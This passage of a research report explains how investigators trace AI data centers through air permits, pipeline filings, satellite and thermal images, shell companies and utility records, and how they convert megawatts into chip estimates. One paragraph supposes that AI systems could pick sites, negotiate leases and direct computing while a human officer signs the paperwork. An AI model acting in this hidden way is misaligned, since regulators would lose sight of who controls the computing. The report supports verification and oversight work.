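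Texas has quicker permits for smaller polluters. Floodlight, an energy news site, found in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* that at least 38 Texas data centers had received such permits for on-site power since 2024, without public notice or comment. The state can register a small power plant under a "standard permit" within weeks, according to University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede*. Holbrook and colleagues found a 560 MW fuel-cell plant that was authorized 26 days after the state received its application, for a $900 fee. Without public notices, investigators have to search the agency's files to find these permits. Because the fee is so low, a permit is also poor evidence that the plant will be built.

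The first permit may cover only part of a campus. At Stargate Abilene, the developer obtained minor permits in 2024 for 10 turbines and 62 diesel generators, then applied a year later for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. In New Mexico, the developers of Oracle's Project Jupiter divided one campus into an East and a West plant, each just under the 250-ton limit. Investigators can estimate a site's size more accurately by adding up all the applications at neighboring coordinates.

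The applicant's name on a permit may reveal little about who is behind a project. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Legal Notice and Preliminary Determination for an Air Quality Permit* gives the exact coordinates of the East plant but names only Acoma LLC, with an address in Austin. Oil & Gas Watch's *West Texas ranch could host over 3,400 gas-fired engines for power project* (2026) reports that Enchanted Rock, a generator company, has applied to run 3,428 engines totaling 1,543 MW near Midland, Texas, for an undisclosed "third party." By contrast, a draft of the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Federal Operating Permit* for a site in San Antonio names Vantage Data Centers TX21, LLC and gives its business as data processing and hosting. A search by industry could find the Vantage site but would probably miss the other two, whose applicants look like power companies.

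A project's opponents sometimes do this work first. In a July 2026 notice of intent to sue, the Environmental Integrity Project (2026) gave the street addresses of two San Antonio campuses and put their on-site plants at 423 MW of gas and 454 MW of backup diesel.

### Gas pipelines and Form EIA-860

Few other new customers in a rural county would use as much gas as a plant of this size. The Nexus Hubbard campus has a contract for 150 million cubic feet a day, enough to run about 750 MW of engines. At the same ratio, a 2.1 GW plant would need 420 million.

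Companies building interstate pipelines have to file with FERC. A pipeline within Texas mainly needs approval from the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas there. Holbrook and colleagues found that Crusoe had filed for its own 16-inch pipeline at Abilene. That filing directly links the data center's developer to its fuel supply. The customer named in a filing can also be a utility. A new 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana will supply power plants that serve Meta's Hyperion campus, but Entergy is buying the space on it. The pipeline is due to enter service 19 months after its federal filing in July 2026, so investigators have plenty of warning.

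Pipeline filings also help check a developer's schedule. The pipeline for Project Jupiter was due to start service on August 15, 2026, but had no approved route by then. The pipeline company moved the date to February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect gas to arrive in April or May. A site can start without a pipeline, though, because suppliers can truck in compressed gas.

Form EIA-860, EIA's yearly census of power plants, leaves out off-grid sites, though it would be ideal for this search if it covered them. EIA publishes each plant's name, operator and location, along with the capacity, fuel and starting date of every generator. Monthly updates include planned units. But a plant has to report only if its generators total at least 1 MW and the site has a grid connection that lets it draw or deliver power. Almost every AI data center that runs its own plant is large enough to meet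 the first condition, but a fully off-grid campus doesn't have to report even if it has 2 GW of engines.

The form is much more useful for partly connected sites. The 500 MW campus described earlier, which takes only 50 MW from the grid, would have to report all 450 MW of its own generation. If EIA's files showed a large new gas plant with no utility buying its output, a nearby data center would be one likely explanation.

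### Land, taxes and equipment orders

Land records can appear shortly before generating equipment arrives at a site. An xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, in July 2025, and turbines began arriving in August. A deed for an old power plant with a gas supply is worth checking if the buyer is a new company with no history in the power business.

A developer that wants a tax break may have to describe its plans in public. Thomas reports that Doña Ana County, New Mexico, approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds and a 30-year property tax abatement for Project Jupiter. Trailblazer Infrastructure, which is developing a site in Sweetwater, Texas, included $120 million for a 31-mile gas pipeline extension in its tax-financing plan, which showed how the site would get its fuel. These filings miss developers that don't seek tax breaks, and they show planned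 rather than actual spending.

Equipment orders may appear earlier still. Crusoe ordered 10 turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, almost 1 GW in total. It then ordered another 1.21 GW from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company, for delivery from 2027. The main weakness of this evidence is that an order shows that a company will have generators, but not where it will install them. Thomas, for example, expects Crusoe to install some of its turbines "at Stargate Abilene or other sites".

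### Satellite and thermal images

Satellite images are useful for checking whether a permitted plant has been built. In May 2026, Thomas could see 18 of the 32 gas engines planned for EdgeConneX's site in New Albany, Ohio. If the engines are all the same size, that was about 71 MW of the 126 MW planned for the first phase. Combining the engine ratings in the permit with a count from satellite images gives a better estimate of installed capacity than either source alone.

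A thermal camera can show whether an engine is running, which an ordinary image can't. Floodlight's thermal images of Stargate Abilene from late March 2026 show a turbine running. Crusoe says it will use the turbines only for backup, although the permit allows continuous use. A single image can't show whether the turbines are only for backup, because companies also run backup machines for tests. Finding out would require several visits, preferably at different hours.

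### OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County

OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, near Abilene, is planned for 1.4 GW of IT capacity. Holbrook and colleagues report that it will use more than 500 Jenbacher J624 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. Five hundred of these engines could produce 2.125 GW, about 50% more than the planned IT capacity.

The relevant air permit application is number 182467. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* lists two engine models and the plant's emissions, but not the number of engines. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, named after the developer's title for the campus, takes the numbers from a TCEQ filing:

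- Up to 250 J620 engines × 3.22 MW = 805 MW
- Up to 370 J624 engines × 4.80 MW = 1,776 MW
- Total = 2,581 MW

The emissions in the state's summary provide a rough check. VoltaGrid, the applicant, proposes about 10.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. If gas engines emit about half a ton per megawatt-hour, a reasonable assumption, the plant would generate 21.3 million MWh, equal to 2,426 MW running all year. A rate 10 percent higher would bring this down to about 2,200 MW, so the emissions can't show which total is right. But they do confirm that the plant is far larger than 1.4 GW. (Nitrogen oxides would be a worse guide, because they depend heavily on the pollution controls.)

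The count of "over five hundred" J624 engines doesn't match the filing, which allows 370. It may come from an equipment order. Cleanview reports that the engines' manufacturer received a 2.3 GW order for Oracle's Texas data centers, which would be about 541 engines at 4.25 MW each. Developers can also change their mix of engines after they apply.

The table shows one way to account for the 2,125 MW. At the assumed PUE of 1.25, cooling and electrical losses add a quarter to the computers' power demand.

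| Use of generating capacity | MW |
|---|---|
| Computers | 1,400 |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 350 |
| Backup engines | 132 |
| Remaining margin | 243 |
| Total | 2,125 |

The backup figure is based on the ratio in an earlier approval. ConstructionOwners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid* (2025), citing Business Insider, reports that the state had approved 210 engines totaling 700 MW, 13 of them (about 6 percent) for backup. The remaining margin could cover maintenance, weaker output in hot weather and sudden changes in the computers' demand.

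Running this calculation backward to estimate IT capacity is risky. Dividing the 2,581 MW in the filing by 1.25 gives 2,065 MW, almost 50 percent too much. Using only the first approval would have given 560 MW, less than half the capacity actually planned.

The application is in VoltaGrid LLC's name. The state's summary mentions "a nearby data center" but doesn't name Oracle, OpenAI or Vantage, which is developing the campus. TCEQ's *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit* adds the coordinates, the filing date (December 12, 2025) and the place where anyone can read the application, the Abilene Public Library. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026), a state record for a small operations building at "Power Block 1", lists VoltaGrid as the owner and the tenant as "Not Assigned".

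The companies themselves disclosed the connection to OpenAI. A fact sheet from September 2025 (Oracle, 2025) links the Shackelford campus to OpenAI, Vantage, VoltaGrid and on-site Jenbacher engines. The sheet is marked confidential, but ConstructionOwners reports that officials received it in a press kit during a site tour. Without the sheet and the public announcement the same day, an investigator could have found the campus and its power plant but would have had to guess who would use the campus.

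Satellite images could also have revealed the site before the permit application for the full plant. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to August 2025, four months before the application. The images could have shown a big construction site, but not that it would need more than 2 GW of engines.

Even with these records, researchers disagreed by almost a year about when the campus would start operating. Epoch AI took the first building's completion date from state records, added six months for installation and testing, and estimated August 2027. Cleanview compared the campus's progress with that of Stargate Abilene and expected first power between late 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that operations would begin imminently. Thermal images of running engines would be better evidence than these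 forecasts, though engineers test new engines for weeks before the computers need them.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's data centers show what happens when a company runs generators without an air permit. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, the company ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, said had no permits. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

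Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. A search of Tennessee's permits would have missed the plant, and for months so would a search of Mississippi's. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that in July 2025 Mississippi's environmental agency wrote that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a trailer, so it didn't require a permit. The NAACP alleges that xAI then installed turbines from August to December and had at least 27 on site by April 2026, totaling at least 495 MW. The state didn't approve a permit until March 2026, and that was for a permanent plant with 41 turbines.

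State officials therefore knew about the Southaven turbines from the start, and outsiders added evidence that the turbines were running. Floodlight filmed them with a thermal camera on a drone in early 2026, nearly two weeks after the Environmental Protection Agency ruled that such turbines need permits. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, published the footage on its page about the case.

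The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on April 14. It argues that Mississippi had no power to exempt the turbines from the federal Clean Air Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. In May, the NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continued (NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026)). The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and tried to have it dismissed, citing national security.

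Judge Debra Brown let the department take part but refused on October 19 to dismiss the case. On October 30 she rejected xAI's own motion and held that the turbines weren't mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan. She hasn't decided whether xAI is liable, and as of early November she hadn't ruled on the request to stop the turbines.

The plant kept growing, from 59 turbines in July (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*) to 69 in October (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). The state had let some turbines run five months beyond the usual twelve because the permanent plant was late. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has promised to remove all 69 by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*.

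An NAACP victory would make it harder to run a large turbine plant without leaving a permit record. But Holbrook and colleagues explain that portable piston engines can still avoid the ordinary permits for fixed plants if they stay on a site for less than a year. A company could bring in several hundred megawatts of them, and the first public evidence might be a photograph or a neighbor's noise complaint.

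### Searching without an address

Researchers and journalists have used these methods successfully on real sites. Floodlight found dozens of data centers through permits, Thomas counted engines in satellite images, and thermal images showed turbines running in Abilene and Southaven. But these examples don't show what share of sites the methods would find, because the people taking the images already knew where to look and nobody could count the sites that the permit searches missed.

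Verifying an AI agreement could require searching for sites that nobody has reported, which is harder. Scher and Thiergart only proposed power grid analysis, and it wouldn't directly find an off-grid campus. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW threshold for satellites is more relevant, but it doesn't show what share of larger sites an analyst would find. Epoch AI's 46 percent coverage estimate comes closer to a detection rate, but it combines all of Epoch AI's methods and measures capacity instead of the number of sites.

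Data centers always produce heat, which could help locate them, but satellites have limited ability to detect it. At 43 percent efficiency, a 2,125 MW engine plant would burn about 4.9 GW of fuel, and nearly all that energy would end up as heat. Spread over the 1,200 acres that Cleanview gives for the Shackelford campus, the heat would average about 1,000 watts per square meter, similar to strong midday sunshine. But much of it would leave in exhaust and warm air, which satellites that measure surface temperature largely miss. The thermal sensors on the Landsat satellites, a common public source, also average over areas about 100 meters across, far larger than a single engine. Drones can pick out individual turbines, but can't search an area as large as a state.

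False alarms could be as much of a problem as missed sites. Suppose a state has 50 large data centers and 20,000 other big industrial buildings, and a program for scanning satellite images finds 90 percent of the data centers but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings. It would flag 45 data centers and 200 warehouses, factories and cold stores, so fewer than one in five flagged buildings would be a data center. Checking the 245 sites against air permits and gas lines would shorten the list quickly. To test the method fairly, researchers could choose a region whose data centers are already known from permits, give analysts the images but not the permits, and count both the data centers they miss and the buildings they wrongly flag.

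## Tracing a connection request to the company in control

Permits and satellite images can show where a campus is and roughly how big it will be, but the name on its paperwork is often a project company's. Several other companies may have a stake in the same building, and a connection record normally names just one or two of them.

### Who owns, runs and uses a site

Suppose a farmer leases land to a developer, which puts the lease and the electricity contract in the name of a project company. The developer leases the finished building to a cloud company and hires a contractor to run it. The cloud company installs chips that a finance company owns, then rents them by the hour to an AI developer. A newspaper could call almost any of these companies the one behind the data center.

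| Party | Role | Where its name normally appears |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Owns the site | Deeds, and the proof of site control in the utility's file |
| Developer | Plans and builds the site | Permits and tax filings, unless it uses a project company |
| Project company | Holds the site and signs contracts | Connection request, land lease, tax agreement |
| Utility customer | Holds the electricity account | Service contract and bills |
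| Building operator | Runs the power and cooling | Some air permits, and perhaps NERC's future list |
| Chip owner | Owns the computers | No connection record, but sometimes a lender's public notice of collateral |
| Tenant | Leases the building or its capacity | Normally no connection record |
| Tenant's cloud customers | Rent computing time | No connection record |

The project company and the utility customer are usually the same. A large technology company that builds for itself may fill every role except the last, that of the cloud customer. AI Now Institute's *Transparency*, a set of policy proposals from a research organization that studies AI's social effects, gives the example of Amazon, which sells cloud services to the software company Palantir. Palantir wouldn't appear on Amazon's electricity bill.

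Anyone mapping data centers has to decide which of these companies define a site. Epoch AI groups neighboring buildings if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. One landlord's campus could therefore count as a single data center even if two AI companies each own and control their own chips there.

### From "Project Sucre" to Meta

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana's Richland Parish (the equivalent of a county) shows how much an investigator can learn from public records. Meta first approached the state in early 2024, according to *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025). That summer, a Delaware company named Laidley, LLC applied for a water quality certification for "Project Sucre," a data center campus on more than 2,250 acres of farmland near Holly Ridge. Power Magazine's *Entergy Louisiana Eyes 2.2 GW of New Gas-Fired Generation* quotes the application,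 which gave the nearest roads but not Meta's name.

Laidley also wanted a tax break. The Northwest Louisiana Finance Authority's *Economic Development Financing Term Sheet* (2024) sets out a 30-year deal in which Laidley would pay as little as 20 percent of the normal property tax on land and buildings, and none on movable property such as servers. Parish commissioners approved the tax breaks in July 2024, according to Moneywise's *Meta got a $3.3 billion tax break*. Each January, Laidley would have to certify any further investment it wanted to count toward a lower tax rate. Those certificates could help an investigator follow the campus's growth.

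On October 30, 2024, the utility Entergy Louisiana asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve three new gas plants, totaling 2,262 MW, to serve one large customer. Entergy blacked out the customer's name in the application (docket U-37425) but left in enough detail for a reader to match the customer with Laidley.

| Detail | Laidley's records | Entergy's application |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Near Holly Ridge, Richland Parish | Holly Ridge, Richland Parish |
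| Purpose | Data center campus | Data center |
| Investment | $5 billion to more than $10 billion | At least $5 billion |
| Permanent jobs | 300 to 500 | 300 to 500 |
| Land | More than 2,250 acres | A 1,400-acre state-owned site |

The acreage differs, perhaps because the state owned only part of the land. The other details match so closely that these are very unlikely to be two different projects.

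Linking Laidley to Meta was harder. The project's size suggested that the customer was one of a handful of technology companies. The customer had also agreed to pay for 1,500 MW of solar power, or solar with storage, but several of those companies buy clean power on that scale. Axios' *Meta planning big data center in Louisiana* (2024) identified Meta on November 19, citing an unnamed source with direct knowledge. According to Tomich's *Meta goes all in on gas to power a mega data center* (2024), Foster Campbell, one of the state's utility commissioners, then confirmed Meta's involvement to the Shreveport Times. At a commission meeting that week, Campbell praised the project without naming Meta. Meta announced the campus on December 4.

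An investigator using only the records could therefore have learned the site, the customer's legal name and the approximate scale before any announcement, but the parent company's name came from people who already knew it.

A bill to make it easier to sell a large piece of state land also suggests that a buyer is waiting, even if the text doesn't identify one. Businessweek reports that Meta secured the rights to its data center site through a shell company and at first leased the land, because state law barred a sale without public bidding. The state then changed the law and sold the land for $12.5 million. Floodlight's *Louisiana senator helped secure Meta's largest data center* identifies a state senator who co-sponsored two bills that enabled the deal.

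### The same customer with a new owner

Entergy itself eventually named Meta. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Rule 57 Approval* (August 2025) describes an investment by Meta "through its subsidiary Laidley LLC". The commission approved the gas plants on August 20, 2025.

On the same day, a company called Beignet Investor, LLC registered in Delaware. Two opponents of the project, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the commission in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026) that Beignet now owned Laidley. Citing the Wall Street Journal and a credit rating report, they described Beignet as a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl holds 80 percent and Meta 20 percent. Meta rents the campus from Beignet under a series of four-year leases. Laidley is still the only company that has signed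 the electricity contract with Entergy.

A researcher who had listed Laidley as a Meta subsidiary would now have the right tenant but the wrong owner, although the customer's name never changed. Entergy's other customers have good reason to care who owns Laidley, because they may have to cover the cost of the gas plants if it stops paying. An AI regulator would probably care more about Meta, as long as Meta decides what the computers run.

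Entergy's contract requires a parent guaranty, a promise that Laidley's parent will pay if Laidley doesn't. Utilities want these guaranties because a project company may own nothing except the site. A guaranty is one of the better records of which company is backing a connection request, but it can go out of date. The two groups argue that the only signed guaranty came from Meta, which is no longer Laidley's parent, and complain that Entergy didn't tell the commission about the change.

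### The unnamed tenant at Delta Forge 1

In Rapides Parish, also in Louisiana, almost everything about a data center is public except who will use it. The developer, Applied Digital, negotiated with officials there under the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel." The campus is now called Delta Forge 1. The local utility, Cleco (2026), confirmed in May that it would supply the campus. The campus could need up to 430 MW, which would be the most any Cleco customer has ever used, according to Business Report's *Cleco’s $3.6B data center deal could reshape central Louisiana’s energy landscape*.

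Applied Digital announced a tenant on April 23, 2026, the day a local development board approved the project. Applied Digital (2026) described the tenant only as a "U.S. based high investment-grade hyperscaler", meaning a very large cloud or internet company with a strong credit rating. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would all fit. The lease covers 300 MW of IT capacity, enough for about 230,000 H100 chips, and is worth about $7.5 billion over roughly 15 years.

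Three months later, Applied Digital leased out 210 MW at another campus, Delta Forge 2. PTC's *Applied Digital signs 210 MW lease at Delta Forge 2* (2026) gives the location only as "a southern state". The tenant is also an unnamed hyperscaler, which already had two leases with Applied Digital. The Delta Forge leases work out to almost the same rent, about $1.67 million and $1.65 million per MW per year. They might have the same tenant, or this might just be the going rate. An investigator who guessed wrong could attribute hundreds of thousands of chips to the wrong company.

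An investigator could make a similar mistake with Entergy's later filings. The Madison Journal's *Filing notice* reports that in March 2026 Entergy sought approval for more power plants to serve "a new customer" in northeast Louisiana. Entergy has also announced an additional agreement with Meta in that region. The customer may well be Meta again, but an investigator would need a match as close as the one for Laidley before concluding that it is.

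### Confidentiality agreements with officials

Local officials often know more than the records show but have agreed not to disclose it. Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) found that at least 50 Louisiana officials had signed confidentiality agreements with the state's economic development agency since Governor Jeff Landry took office. No elected official had signed one in his predecessor's last four years in office. The agreements forbid officials to name the company, and the agency gives each project a code name, such as "Project Gondor." Meta also required everyone in its negotiations to sign its own confidentiality agreement.

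Nondisclosure agreements are also common in Virginia, where two researchers found them in 25 of 31 cases. AI Now, which cites the researchers' own article, describes the cases as localities, while Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes them as projects.

The agreements can themselves be useful evidence, because they usually have to name the company whose secrets they protect or one of its subsidiaries. Landry signed one with Laidley in April 2024, according to The Lens, and KPEL reports that US Representative Julia Letlow signed another in June, both before Entergy's application. But reporters obtained these agreements only later, and they would have needed other evidence of who owned Laidley to connect either one to Meta.

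Susan Bourgeois, who heads the economic development agency, argues that companies wouldn't negotiate without confidentiality and that the agreements let her involve more officials early. A company comparing several states doesn't want each to learn what the others have offered. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, told NPR that plans for a new campus can also be inside information about a listed company, and that local officials may not know they mustn't trade on it. The risk of insider trading is a fair reason for secrecy before an announcement, but a weaker one for withholding the tenant's name after the company has announced the lease.

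Some local governments have managed without these agreements. Kenny Havard, president of West Feliciana Parish, refused to use them for a $10 billion data center. The parish posted the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the signed contract on its website. This case shows that such deals can happen without the agreements, though it doesn't prove that every company would accept those terms.

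In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor banned nondisclosure agreements for data center projects handled by agencies he oversees, and legislators in several other states have proposed bans. A ban would let officials say what they know, but it wouldn't require a developer to tell them who its tenant is. Local governments can sometimes get that information by refusing to proceed without it. AI Now reports that commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, would not support a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it.

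### Redacted contracts

Entergy gave the Louisiana commission hundreds of pages of redacted documents about its then-unnamed customer, according to Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center*. Commissioners and their staff can often read parts of a filing that are redacted for the public.

Other details stayed secret after the customer's name became public. The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* describes Laidley as a Meta subsidiary. But the public version of *Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel*, by an expert witness for the project's opponents, redacts how many megawatts the data center would use. Readers could estimate the demand from the size of the proposed gas plants, but the estimate could be off by hundreds of megawatts.

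The opponents also tried to question the customer directly. In March 2025, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Peremptory Exception and Motion* (2025) asked the commission to make Laidley and Meta parties to the case. Parties generally have to answer each other's questions. A customer outside the case can leave the utility to answer for it, and the utility may not know what the customer plans to do with its computers.

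### Why company registries rarely help

Delaware doesn't require a limited liability company to name its owners when it forms. The state's register could show that Laidley existed and when Beignet registered, but not who owned either. According to the opponents' motion, Beignet hadn't registered in Louisiana by January 2026. The credit rating report was much more informative, because lenders wanted to know who would repay $27 billion of debt.

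Congress tried to create a federal record of company owners with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required many companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial crimes unit, who owned or controlled them. In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule, which it can revise, exempting every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a state still had to report, and they could leave out owners who were US persons.

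Reversing the exemption would be of limited help. The reports were never public, although law enforcement and some other agencies could request them. They also named individuals rather than parent companies, and the original rules exempted listed companies and their wholly owned subsidiaries. Laidley therefore wouldn't have had to report under either version of the rules while Meta owned all of it. A report on a small developer's project company might have been more useful, but it still wouldn't have named the company's tenant.

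Commercial trackers mostly get around the problem by combining clues from different sources. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that its researchers found 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate project in a Texas permit database, under the name Longhorn Data Center. It also reports that Meta has used a company named Wildcat LLC. Once an investigator has linked such a name to its parent company, it is worth searching for the name in other counties. Companies can prevent this by using a new name for each site.

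### What a company's name leaves open

Knowing that Meta is Hyperion's tenant doesn't reveal what Meta does there. It could train a new model, run existing ones for its apps or rent some of the machines to another company. The utility would send the same bill to the same customer in each case. If Meta rented machines to an AI developer, the developer's name would be in Meta's sales records, which no utility collects.

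Connection records also can't show whether people or AI systems direct a company. A utility checks that its customer can pay and that whoever signs the contract is authorized to. If AI systems chose a site, negotiated the lease and decided what to run, a human officer could still sign the application, and it would look like any other. A lack of employees would be weak evidence of AI control, because many ordinary project companies have none. A regulator would need internal records and interviews to find out who makes the decisions, though a connection record could at least show which company to ask.

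### Whether connection records should name the tenant

AI Now wants developers to disclose every company involved in a data center, including shell companies, operators, financiers and end users. States would bar developers from withholding the names as trade secrets, and a federal agency would collect an updated list each year. AI Now also wants states to review sites that could use 20 MW or more, including those that generate their own power. This review would cover many of the campuses missing from connection records.

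The strongest argument for recording tenants is that a regulator could then match sites with chip sales data. If it knew that a company had leased 300 MW at Delta Forge 1, it could compare that capacity with the company's chip purchases. A large mismatch would be a reason to investigate further.

Utilities and grid operators might have their own practical reason to know the tenant's name. ERCOT's 2026 survey already asks about ownership, but in a leased building the tenant usually schedules the computing work, so it may be the only company that can quickly reduce demand in an emergency.

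A workable rule could require disclosure of the utility customer's ultimate parent and any company entitled to use more than, say, a quarter of the site's IT capacity. It would leave out small cloud customers but would have identified both Meta at Hyperion and the tenant at Delta Forge 1.

Companies would object that naming them exposes their plans to competitors. Applied Digital's announcement gave the size, length and value of its lease but left out the tenant's name, which would have told rivals who was expanding. A regulator could keep the name confidential until the site opened. The law would need to require publication at that point, or the name might stay secret indefinitely, as customer-specific information does under Texas's Senate Bill 6.

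Physical security is a harder objection to dismiss. A spy or saboteur could use a public list of tenants to find out which ordinary-looking building houses an AI company's most valuable models. Companies already announce many of their largest campuses, so the list would add little risk there, but it could add more for leased buildings. Publishing only the company and the county would reduce the risk somewhat. Even a confidential register could attract hackers, which is a good reason not to collect floor plans or equipment locations.

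A data center's main tenant changes slowly. The lease at Delta Forge 1 runs for about 15 years and Meta's leases for four, so a yearly update, plus a notice whenever the main tenant changes, would be manageable. The complaint that tenants change too often applies mainly to cloud customers, who may rent machines for only a few hours.

A more serious practical problem is that some developers apply for permits before they have a tenant, as AI Now acknowledges. The form could let these developers answer "none yet", provided they name the tenant before the site receives power. The regulator would learn the name later than it might like, but before the tenant could run its chips on grid power.

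## Estimating computing capacity from megawatts

A regulator who knows that Meta uses a site still has to work out how much computing the company can do there. Connection records give a size in megawatts, while rules on AI tend to refer to computing power or numbers of chips. The conversion takes four steps:

1. Requested power × share built = site power
2. Site power ÷ PUE = IT capacity
3. IT capacity ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and networking = number of chips
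4. Number of chips × performance per chip = computing capacity

### A 100 MW request, step by step

The first step adjusts for the gap between the power a developer requests and the most that the finished site will draw. A separate discount covers the chance that the site is never built. ERCOT's April figures suggested that peak use is about 65 percent of the requested power, which is probably an underestimate. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Berkeley Lab's latest model of national demand, that data centers use around half of their connection capacity on average, because they reserve extra power for equipment failures and maintenance. They warn that the evidence for this is poor. Peak use must be higher than average use, so 75 percent is a reasonable guess for the peak.

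The second step removes the power used for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. PUE is usually calculated from a year's energy use, but estimating capacity from megawatts requires the ratio at peak demand, which tends to be a little higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. The 96 AI data centers it covers have 19.6 GW of total capacity and 15.1 GW of IT capacity, a ratio of 1.3.

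Newer sites may use a smaller share of their power for cooling and other overhead. *Chart of the Day* (2026), from the bank MUFG, forecasts that IT equipment will use more than 90 percent of the power at sites designed for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which would mean a PUE below about 1.11. Some companies report IT capacity instead of total site power, as Applied Digital did for its 300 MW lease at Delta Forge 1. Dividing that figure by PUE would subtract the overhead twice.

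The third step has to include the power used by the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment that each AI chip needs, as well as the chip's own power rating. In Nvidia's GB200 systems, a B200 chip can draw 1,200 W. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.14 to cover equipment outside it, such as the switches that connect servers, which gives 2,093 W per chip. At a peak PUE of 1.4, only about 41 percent of a site's power would reach the AI chips themselves.

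The last step uses the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second, according to its data sheet. Epoch AI expresses the total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the site's performance. An H100 can do about 2 quadrillion of these calculations per second and a B200 about 5 quadrillion, so each B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. Chips do fewer calculations per second than their data sheets list when they run real programs.

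For a 100 MW request, the central calculation is:

- 100 MW × 0.75 = 75 MW of site power
- 75 MW ÷ 1.3 = 57.7 MW of IT capacity
- 57.7 MW ÷ 2,093 W = about 27,600 B200 chips
- 27,600 chips × 2.53 = about 70,000 H100-equivalents

### Which assumption matters most

The table compares this result with a pessimistic low case and an optimistic high case. The low case assumes that the site has H100s, which need about 1,274 W each using Epoch AI's older multiplier of 1.82 for servers and networking. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 MW for 100,000 chips implies almost the same power per chip. The high case uses the performance per megawatt that Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects for a Google data center in Nebraska in the third quarter of 2028.

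| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of request built | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Peak PUE | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| IT capacity, MW | 35.7 | 57.7 | 83.3 |
| Chips | H100 | B200 | Google's projected 2028 mix |
| H100-equivalents per MW of IT capacity | 785 | 1,207 | 2,289 |
| H100-equivalents at the site | 28,000 | 70,000 | 191,000 |

The high result is almost seven times the low one. Changing one assumption at a time, with the others at their central values, shows where the difference comes from.

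| Assumption changed | H100-equivalents, low value | H100-equivalents, high value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | 45,000 | 132,000 | 2.9 |
| Share of request built | 46,000 | 93,000 | 2.0 |
| Peak PUE | 65,000 | 75,000 | 1.2 |

The type of chip matters most, and an investigator can often narrow it down. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from the owner and the opening date, assuming that companies install chips about three months after buying them. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own chips. An investigator who knows only the project company has to guess the chip type, so the tenant's name helps in estimating a site's computing capacity as well as in establishing who controls it.

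Satellite images can replace the first two steps. Epoch AI counts the cooling units outside a building, measures their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove, which gives the IT capacity. At another Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly what a permit stated. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an impossible 1.5 GW. The method also doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

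Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. A site estimated at 57.7 MW would probably have between 41 and 81 MW. That range is about as wide as the 38 to 77 MW from assuming a share built of 50 to 100 percent, but it reflects installed equipment. Combining sources reduces the uncertainty more. For each building at Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW.

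### Why newer chips get more from a megawatt

A B200 can draw 71 percent more power than an H100 but does about two and a half times as many calculations. Once servers and networking are included, a megawatt of IT capacity supports 54 percent more computing with B200s than with H100s. Chipmakers keep reducing the energy each calculation needs and devoting more of each chip to the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use.

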